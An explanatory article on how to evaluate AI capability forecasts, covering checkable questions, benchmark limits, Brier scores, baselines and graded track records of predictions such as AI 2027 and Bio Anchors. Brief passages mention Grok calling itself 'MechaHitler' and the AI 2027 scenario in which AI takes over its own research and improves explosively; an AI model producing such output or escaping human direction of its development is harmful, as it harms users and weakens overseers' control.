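# How to weigh competing forecasts and track records about AI capability progress

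## What makes a forecast or a capability claim checkable?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effect on the world. Researchers, company executives, economists and amateurs give dates that differ by decades. Much of the difference arises because they are forecasting different events. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 2047 for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

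Those figures appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked it. The review distinguishes three events: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; people use it in products; and it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist may predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, which each forecast defines in its own way) by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

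### Four claims about what AI can do

Claims about present systems involve the same confusion. Someone who says that AI "can do" software engineering or computer security may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a system passed a test, that it can do the real task, that people use it for that task, or that using it improves the results.

| Claim | Evidence in coding | Evidence in security |
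|---|---|---|
| A system passed a test | A score on SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems from real Python projects | A score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions |
| It can do the real task | Maintainers of a working project accept its pull requests (proposed changes), and someone counts the rejected ones too | Developers confirm that it found an unknown vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use) in their software, and someone counts the false alarms |
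| People use it for the task | Records of how much accepted code came from it, across a stated set of projects | Records showing that security teams, or attackers, rely on it |
| Its use improves results | A trial that assigns the tool at random and measures time and defects | Faster repairs or fewer break-ins than at similar organisations without the tool |

SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. By the end of 2025, the best scores were 80.9% on the first and 82% on the second, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. These scores settle claims about benchmark performance but leave much uncertain about how well a model would do real work. In a security competition task, like those in Cybench, somebody has planted a flaw to find. A real program may have none worth finding, and a person must spend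 time checking every false report. Even the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, is based on test results.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system will be in practice, and that a model can raise its score by memorising answers. It also cautions that performance depends heavily on the examples and the wording of the prompt, so a poor result is weak evidence that a system cannot do something. A single high score or failed test is therefore not enough to establish what a system can do.

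*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for using a convenient metric in place of what people actually want to measure, without evidence that the two correlate. One of its examples is pass@k, which counts a coding problem as solved if any of *k* attempts passes the tests. Pass@k doesn't measure how hard it is for a programmer to pick the right attempt out of ten without an answer key.

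*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks offer little evidence about whether people take up a tool, work around it or ignore it. Sales are more informative about use, and Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. But sales don't show whether customers' work improved, and customers' own reports may be wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial is weak evidence about later tools, but it shows why a claim about results needs a measurement.

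### Turning a slogan into a forecast

A checkable forecast has an event, a date, a probability (or, for a quantity, an interval) and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. "AI will soon write most code" is not checkable because it has no date or probability and does not specify whose code counts or how much human editing is allowed.

A number and a deadline are not enough to make a forecast checkable if it is unclear what is being counted. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. To judge this, one has to decide whose code he meant, since a claim about Anthropic's code is a different forecast from one about code written by all the world's programmers. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the charitable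 reading, Anthropic's own code, and still concluded seven months later that the prediction had probably not come true.

A private forecaster's website has a more careful forecast. *AI-generated code will account for more than 30% of commits* gives a 70% probability that AI-generated code will pass that share of commits (saved sets of changes) in the 50 most-starred repositories on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, by December 31, 2026. The forecast has all the parts, but its definition is weak. It counts commits that one can "reasonably" attribute to AI assistance and allows an analysis of coding style as evidence, so two honest judges could arrive at different totals. Assistance is also a lower bar than the generation claimed in the headline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks question writers in its checklist to make sure that the headline claims neither more nor less than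 the criteria.

A stricter version might read: "There is a 60% chance that more than half of the commits that 50 listed projects accept between July 1 and December 31, 2027, will carry a label naming an AI tool as author or co-author. A published script will do the count. The forecast is void if fewer than 40 of the projects still require such labels." Anyone could score this forecast, but it would miss AI-assisted code submitted without the label.

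Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for defined terms, an authoritative source, a fallback if that source disappears, and a plan for borderline cases. They also recommend forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails this test because nobody has said how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The remedy is to ask several narrower questions that together cover the theme. The choice of source also matters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) rejects a question about whether AI investment will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar" because such a report may never appear.

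Ambiguous wording can go unnoticed for years. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. As the end of 2021 approached, the two sides could not tell who had won because they had never defined "regularly" or "restaurant", and they needed an arbiter. Even clear criteria can measure the wrong thing. In another example from the same paper, North Korea launched a missile before the deadline, but the question resolved as "No" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense and none came.

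AI questions run into both problems. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level ...* (2021) has a web address about when computers will be "competent programmers", but it asks about a much narrower test result on contest-style coding problems, with one attempt at each. When a question cannot be fixed, nobody gets a score. LordNPython (2023), in *When will a free and public AI be able to write working ...*, asked about programs at least 50,000 lines long. The question drew 38 forecasters on Metaculus before the site annulled it in June 2024.

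People can learn from a long-range forecast early only if it includes predictions for dates before the final one. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting at all, but wished that the company had added interim predictions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was good. Even if 70% is the right probability for an event, the event should fail to happen three times in ten. Readers can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance will happen.

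Checking a forecaster's success rate takes many forecasts. Distinguishing a true 70% rate from a 60% one by two standard errors requires roughly 84 independent questions. AI questions are often far from independent, since one strong new model can decide a dozen of them on the same day.

Checking a forecast also requires a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It deserves credit for publishing the misses, but readers can't tell from the verdicts alone how well calibrated the forecasts were. A 48% hit rate would be excellent calibration if the report had given each forecast a 50% chance, and terrible if it had given each a 90% chance.

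The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

- A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.
- A 70% forecast scores 0.09 or 0.49.
- A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

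Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who says "90%" ten times and is right nine times gets an average score of 0.09. If they are right only seven times, the average is 0.25, the same as if they had said "50%" every time. If the State of AI Report had attached 90% to each of its 69 forecasts, and partial hits counted as misses, its score would have been about 0.43.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they believe *p* and state *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. The meteorologist Glenn Brier designed the score this way because he had seen weather forecasters "hedging" and "playing the system". In Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed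 in Terms of Probability*, he remarked that anyone who hoped to beat the score by stating only zeros and ones was fooling only himself.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

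### What a score has to beat

A Brier score is informative only when compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions. A score of 0.10, for example, would be very poor on questions such as "Will the sun rise?"

Brier made this comparison himself. The ten actual rain forecasts had an error score of 0.19, less than half the 0.42 that a constant forecast of 30% would have scored. He added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On the scale used here, the scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Brier also noted that nobody knows the 30% in advance, so a fair baseline has to use an average estimated from past records.

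For AI progress, the natural baselines to compare a forecast with are "no change" and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change. A survey that AI Digest, an AI explainer site, ran for 2025 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Epoch AI gives the starting value, median forecast and outcome for each question, and subtracting these values gives the last two columns below.

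| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast missed by | "No change" missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, older starting score | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, newer starting score | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

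On Cybench, the forecasters were badly off but still far more accurate than a forecast of "no change". The coding forecast looks much better than "no change" if the starting point is the older score, but only slightly better if it is the newer one, which OpenAI's o3 model set around the time of the survey. On public concern, "no change" was much more accurate than the forecasters.

A trend rule needs to be specified as carefully as a forecast. Many survey respondents expected AI companies' revenue to grow two- or threefold in the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Tripling the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, slightly worse than the median forecast. But that figure relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, and tripling Epoch AI's year-end estimate of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is better than the median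 forecast. Anyone who claims to have beaten the trend should name the starting point and the growth rate, preferably before the outcome is known.

### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule describes how far a new observation should move a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

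The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a software company thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a new AI agent (a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task) can fix most of the company's routine bugs. The agent's developer then announces a very high benchmark score. Using invented numbers, suppose such a score had a 90% chance of appearing if the agent can do the job and a 60% chance if it cannot. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 3, or 1 to 2, and the probability rises from 25% to 33%.

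If the company had run a blind trial instead, its own engineers might have accepted eight of the agent's ten fixes. If that result had a 60% chance under the hopeful hypothesis and a 10% chance under the other, the likelihood ratio would be 6, which would raise the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

The benchmark score moved the estimate so little because it was fairly likely either way. Arguments about evidence are usually about these likelihoods. Someone who thinks that developers tune their models to the test, or that the answers leaked into the training data, will put the 60% even higher. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that supports this worry. When GPT-4 was given questions from a popular knowledge test with one answer option removed, it could guess the missing option 57% of the time.

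### Median, most likely date and interval

Forecasts of when something will happen spread probability over many years, and the common ways to summarise that spread are easy to confuse. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The mode is the most likely year. A 90% interval leaves out the earliest 5% and the latest 5% of the probability.

A forecast's mode, median and 90% interval can give very different dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% each in 2029, 2030 and 2031, and 35% in later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. If 5% of the probability lies beyond 2060, the 90% interval runs from 2027 to 2060. If the event has not happened by the start of 2028, that does little to discredit the forecaster, who gave that outcome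 an 80% chance.

Intervals also cover different amounts of probability. An undated copy of the Metaculus question on competition-level coding shows a median of 2027 and a range of 2025 to 2029. Metaculus labels the ends of that range as quartiles, so it is a 50% interval, and the forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of a date after 2029. Across many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain the answer about nine times in ten. Width matters too, because an interval from 2026 to 2200 will almost never miss but is useless.

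Confusing a forecast's mode with its median has already produced misleading news. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, came out in April 2025. By then the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved from 2027 to 2028, but the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. By January 2026, his median for AGI, in the demanding sense of matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, was the end of 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared the old mode with the new median. If a year given without a month is taken to mean its midpoint, as the group does, that comparison shows a delay of about three and a half years, whereas the median had moved by two and a half.

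## How have confident predictions of fast and of slow progress turned out?

Confident predictions of both fast and slow AI progress have failed. People who expected fast progress mostly got the date wrong, and some assumed that a machine that masters one part of a job will soon do all of it. People who expected AI to stall did worst when they named a particular thing that machines would never do, or not for many years. Many of these predictions are famous because they failed, so they are better evidence of where predictions go wrong than of how often experts are right.

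### Fast predictions and their deadlines

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". In 1985 no machine could tidy a room or hold an ordinary conversation. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, but not until 1997, about four times as long as they had predicted.

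Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was partly right about single tasks. In 2020, McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a Google system had outperformed six radiologists at spotting breast cancer in mammograms. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. American hospitals were still short of them in 2025, and following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. He told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

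Dario Amodei set a much shorter deadline, predicting in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. In the transcript of the event, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The "may" makes this second claim much weaker. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, although he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too. People who quote him as predicting the end of programming jobs within a year leave all this out.

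Amodei looked back on the prediction in early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. "That happened, at least at some places," he said, naming Anthropic and many users of its models. This is a weaker claim than the original, which was about "the code" and wasn't limited to particular places. He also said he had made the prediction "eight or nine months ago", though it was nearer eleven, and he didn't say when the share had reached 90%, so his answer doesn't show that this happened by the September 2025 deadline. Redwood Research checked soon after the deadline and thought it had not.

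His claim that AI writing 90% of lines of code is "a very weak criterion" was better supported. It is the lowest level on a scale he laid out for Patel, followed by 100% of lines, 90% of a software engineer's present tasks, 100% of those tasks, and finally a 90% fall in demand for engineers. The lowest level is far below the others. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of only 20–40% in autumn 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

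### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic has made a much bigger prediction, which is still open. In a March 2025 post about its recommendations to the White House, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI" it means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In his fuller description, Amodei adds that they can work on their own for days or weeks and that millions of copies can run at once.

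The strength of Anthropic's claim varies by source. Redwood Research found that the formal submission says only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and that the Amodei essay the post cites says they could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the same month, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two, three or "maybe four years", and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. Critics and defenders can therefore each pick the version that suits their case. Redwood Research assumed the claim meant a probability of about 50% for early 2027, in which case a miss would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

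Redwood Research also supplied a test for the prediction, which Anthropic had not done. It would count the prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of three things: run AI research without human help, do nearly all the remote work of a typical scientific laboratory or company, or do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the prediction required progress far faster than the trends at the time. It argued that even after engineering was fully automated, AI might need another one to four years before it could do everything else.

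So that the disagreement could be tested before 2027, Redwood Research sketched the path that Anthropic's date would require. Research engineers at AI companies would be working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and 5 times as fast by September, and AI would be doing practically all of their work by December. Redwood Research itself expected them to be working about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026.

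AI progress so far seems to be ahead of what Redwood Research expected and behind what Anthropic's date required. In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project cites an April survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding 4 times on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project and usually expects fast progress, discounts this to 2 times. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher behind the 6% estimate, privately put the speedup of all AI research labour at 1.7 times, and the speedup for coding alone is presumably higher. These estimates measure different things and are mostly guesses, and the comparison with the two predictions may not hold if one takes the staff survey at face value.

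Other forecasts for 2027 also can't be fully graded yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

### A scenario that held up well

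Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a story year by year without giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. He described a chatbot craze by 2023, training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI assistants maturing by 2026.

In 2025 Astral Codex Ten wrote that a reader who missed the publication date of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The blog's author helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, so his praise should count for somewhat less. Lunt had no such reason to be kind. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), he calls the 2021 forecasts "quite accurate", even though he thinks *AI 2027* is badly wrong.

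Kokotajlo's forecasts were sometimes too fast and sometimes too slow. He expected censorship and AI-written propaganda to split the internet into hostile political blocs. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, quoted an admission that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", and he explained in the comments that this referred to the scenario containing that forecast, not to *AI 2027*. He was too slow about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. His scenario has AI playing it at expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

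### Predictions of limits

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied to Simon's chess prediction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), pointing out that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He was right to expect the ten-year deadline to pass unmet. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. He answered that he had only described the programs of his day and had never said that computers could not play well, which is a fair defence of his exact words. But he had also argued that good players sense where on the board to look, and had doubted that a machine could play well by searching through moves without this sense. That doubt proved wrong when Deep Blue won by searching some 200 million positions a second.

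In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never going to learn" that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, although everyone knows it. By 2023 OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun still holds that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. The models' correct answers don't settle that question, but they do count against his argument that the knowledge is missing from text.

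Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Striking new image generators appeared within weeks, followed by ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 the following March. People who expect fast progress have quoted the title against him ever since. Marcus says he was writing about reliability and reasoning, and was not claiming that all progress would stop. The essay doesn't specify when deep learning would hit the wall or how to test whether it has, so the dispute could continue indefinitely.

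His dated predictions are easier to judge, and some did well. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish errors and invent facts. OpenAI acknowledged both problems in its technical report three months later. At the start of 2025 he predicted that AI agents would attract hype all year but remain "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses.

That last prediction largely came true, but this is little evidence that Marcus understands AI better than his opponents do. The *AI 2027* team had also written that the agents of 2025 would be "impressive in theory" and "in practice unreliable", so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, will be more informative. They bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries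 worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The economist Bryan Caplan learned unusually quickly that he had underestimated AI progress. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams. Caplan, who had won every public bet he had settled by then, bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm in March. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that "GPT-4 is the wolf". The bet's formal deadline is still more than two years away, but he had allowed six years for an improvement that took less than three months on that exam.

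Lunt has put on record a long list of sceptical predictions for the end of 2027. Some are easy to check, such as that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders, and that nobody will be taking just a month to make games of 2025 quality. "LLMs are broadly acknowledged to be plateauing" is harder to judge, because there is no rule for what counts as broad. He bases his case on a distinction between "shallow" thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, and the "deep" thinking behind good jokes and scientific breakthroughs. He thinks language models are bad at deep thinking because of how engineers build them. He also predicts a superhuman coder in 2050 but calls that figure "essentially worthless", so the 2027 list is the better test of his views.

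### How the *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions

*AI 2027* has dozens of dated details, and its team checked those for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

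| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Top company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best coding score rose only about a fifth as much as the team predicted. It was already about 72% when the scenario came out, so the team had predicted a rise of 13 points by the middle of the year, and the actual rise was 2.5 points. Even at the end of the year, the best score was 80.9%, still below the mid-year prediction.

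The result for time horizons depends on the version of the prediction. The length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's April 2025 model. But the graph the team originally published contained an error and showed a steeper path, and growth was 0.66 times that pace. The team reported both figures, as forecasters should when they correct a mistake, though a critic can reasonably judge the team by the graph that people saw.

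The worst result was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' own research. The team now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so its estimate for the end of 2025 is close to its old estimate for the start of that year.

A wrong starting estimate can distort the measured pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes researchers 1.30 times as fast and expects 1.50 a year later. The true starting figure turns out to be 1.13, and the year ends at 1.33. The speedup rose by 0.20, as predicted, but measured from the old starting figure it rose by only 0.03, which is 15% of the predicted rise.

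The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which mostly kept to schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives computing power almost half the weight and comes out at 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging within each category first, and then across the categories, gives 58–66%. The team prefers this method because it cares more about what the resulting systems can do than about how many chips the companies have. That is a sensible reason, but the choice would be more convincing if the team had made it in April 2025.

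The choice also affects the dates. The scenario covers about 32 months, from April 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 84% it would arrive in mid-2028, and at 58% in late 2029. The team expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and adjusting for that moves the 65% date to mid-2030.

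The qualitative predictions are harder to grade. The team counted as correct its prediction that early agents would struggle to find a wide audience while coding agents took hold. It admitted that some statements about how companies train their models were already true in April 2025. It left open whether xAI's Grok chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 refuted the prediction that AI would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. One commenter, who had expected something closer to daily or weekly retraining, complained that the scenario had models "frequently updated" without defining "frequently".

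In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo now uses about 75%. The figure rose partly because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and company valuations had caught up by the spring. But the team had also dropped its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The change from 65% to 70–90% therefore does not measure how much AI sped up in six months.

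The same update lists new misses. The largest was public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey the team chose, although the team thinks the survey was a poor measure. In the scenario's section on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the team has seen no sign of this. The scenario's prediction of a six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models was more accurate, as the actual gap was about seven months.

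### What the critics of *AI 2027* dispute

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. Its author reported a figure of only 17% for uplift, which he considered the most important part of the forecast because the later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another member of the *AI 2027* team, both replied that the 17% comes mainly from the revised starting point, but they explained the figure differently. Kokotajlo warned readers not to take it as progress at 17% of the expected speed, while Lifland described it as a pace 17% slower than predicted. Lifland also said that nobody can observe uplift directly and that the number is an educated guess, which makes it too uncertain to support either side.

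Revenue is better evidence, and both men pointed out that it was ahead of the scenario. Second Thoughts granted that sales were extraordinary for such a young technology. But it argued that they were still low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores imply, which suggests that the scores overstate how useful the systems are. Revenue can beat a forecast and still be lower than the scores would suggest.

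A reader of the newsletter raised a more serious problem. In the scenario, AI progresses fairly normally until early 2027, then takes over its own research and improves explosively. Accurate predictions for 2025 are evidence about the period of normal progress, but they provide little evidence about whether the explosive improvement will follow. AI Futures Project partly concedes this, since it doubts that anyone will be able to say with high confidence at the end of 2026 whether that improvement will begin in 2027.

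Lunt checked the arithmetic behind the explosive part of the forecast and found that it rests on guesses. To estimate how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the team used four scenarios lasting 0, 2, 5 and 5 years, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. Lunt thinks the probabilities are all close to a quarter because the forecasters had no real information. In the forecast, the next step, to a superintelligent researcher, would take people 19 years, which a 25-fold speedup from AI reduces to months. A large error in either number would make the predicted date badly wrong.

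Lifland agreed that the forecasts involved "a ton of guesswork" and that the team should probably have said so more prominently, but he thinks they are still among the best available and that people need some basis for planning. He also agreed that most of Lunt's predictions were the more likely outcome. *AI 2027* was roughly at his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he had thought there was about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

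In Filan's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said the team had picked many details knowing each was improbable. The goals they gave the AI, for example, had perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. A pace of 65% means the scenario ran faster than events, as Lifland had expected, but it doesn't by itself show that his own forecast was wrong. His median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. He had added the extra time to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

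The group's dates have moved earlier as well as later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### How one wrong number spoiled Bio Anchors

A forecasting model can get most of its inputs about right and still be wrong by decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Bio Anchors", the most influential AI forecast of its time, put the median date for AGI-like systems in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines what went wrong.

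Cotra started by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the computing capacity of the human brain and all the computation that animal brains had performed over the course of evolution. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, meaning the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Doubling the algorithms' efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the estimated requirement.

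| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Later estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.)

Cotra was close on how much money companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer, which explains some of the gap in the first row. Her large error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by 30% a year, while the later estimate is 200%.

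Small differences in yearly growth become enormous when they compound. Suppose that effective compute has to grow by a factor of a trillion, roughly the size of the gap that Astral Codex Ten describes, and that growth is steady. At 3.6 times a year this takes about 22 years. Correcting only the figure for computation cuts it to 18. Correcting only the figure for algorithms cuts it to 13, and correcting both gives 12. (Cotra's own dates were later because her model had the growth in spending slow down eventually.)

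Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like this one but not for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Her adjustment was therefore in the wrong direction, and even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low.

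Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, and that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for important inputs. The model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely, and a realistic range for algorithmic progress would have raised that probability.

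When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of about 2030 for AGI. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a good sign for the method, since many forecasters now expect a date close to 2030. But AGI has not arrived, so the corrected model has so far only matched current opinion, and both could be wrong.

In December 2024, Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025. When she graded them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that they had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

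## How accurate have surveys and forecasting tournaments been?

Surveys and tournaments are a better test of forecasters than famous predictions, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and count every answer. Most forecasters in these exercises underestimated how quickly test scores and AI companies' revenue would rise. But they overestimated several other things, and some of the grading is debatable.

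### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of those she contacted, 352 people, replied. They estimated the year by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, and writing a high-school history essay.

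Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He counted six milestones that arrived before the experts' median date and six that were late, which is roughly the even split one would hope for from medians. The median for the history essay was 2023, and he judged that AI had reached that milestone on time. The only bad miss he found was Angry Birds, where the experts had been 90% sure that AI would have won by then and it had not.

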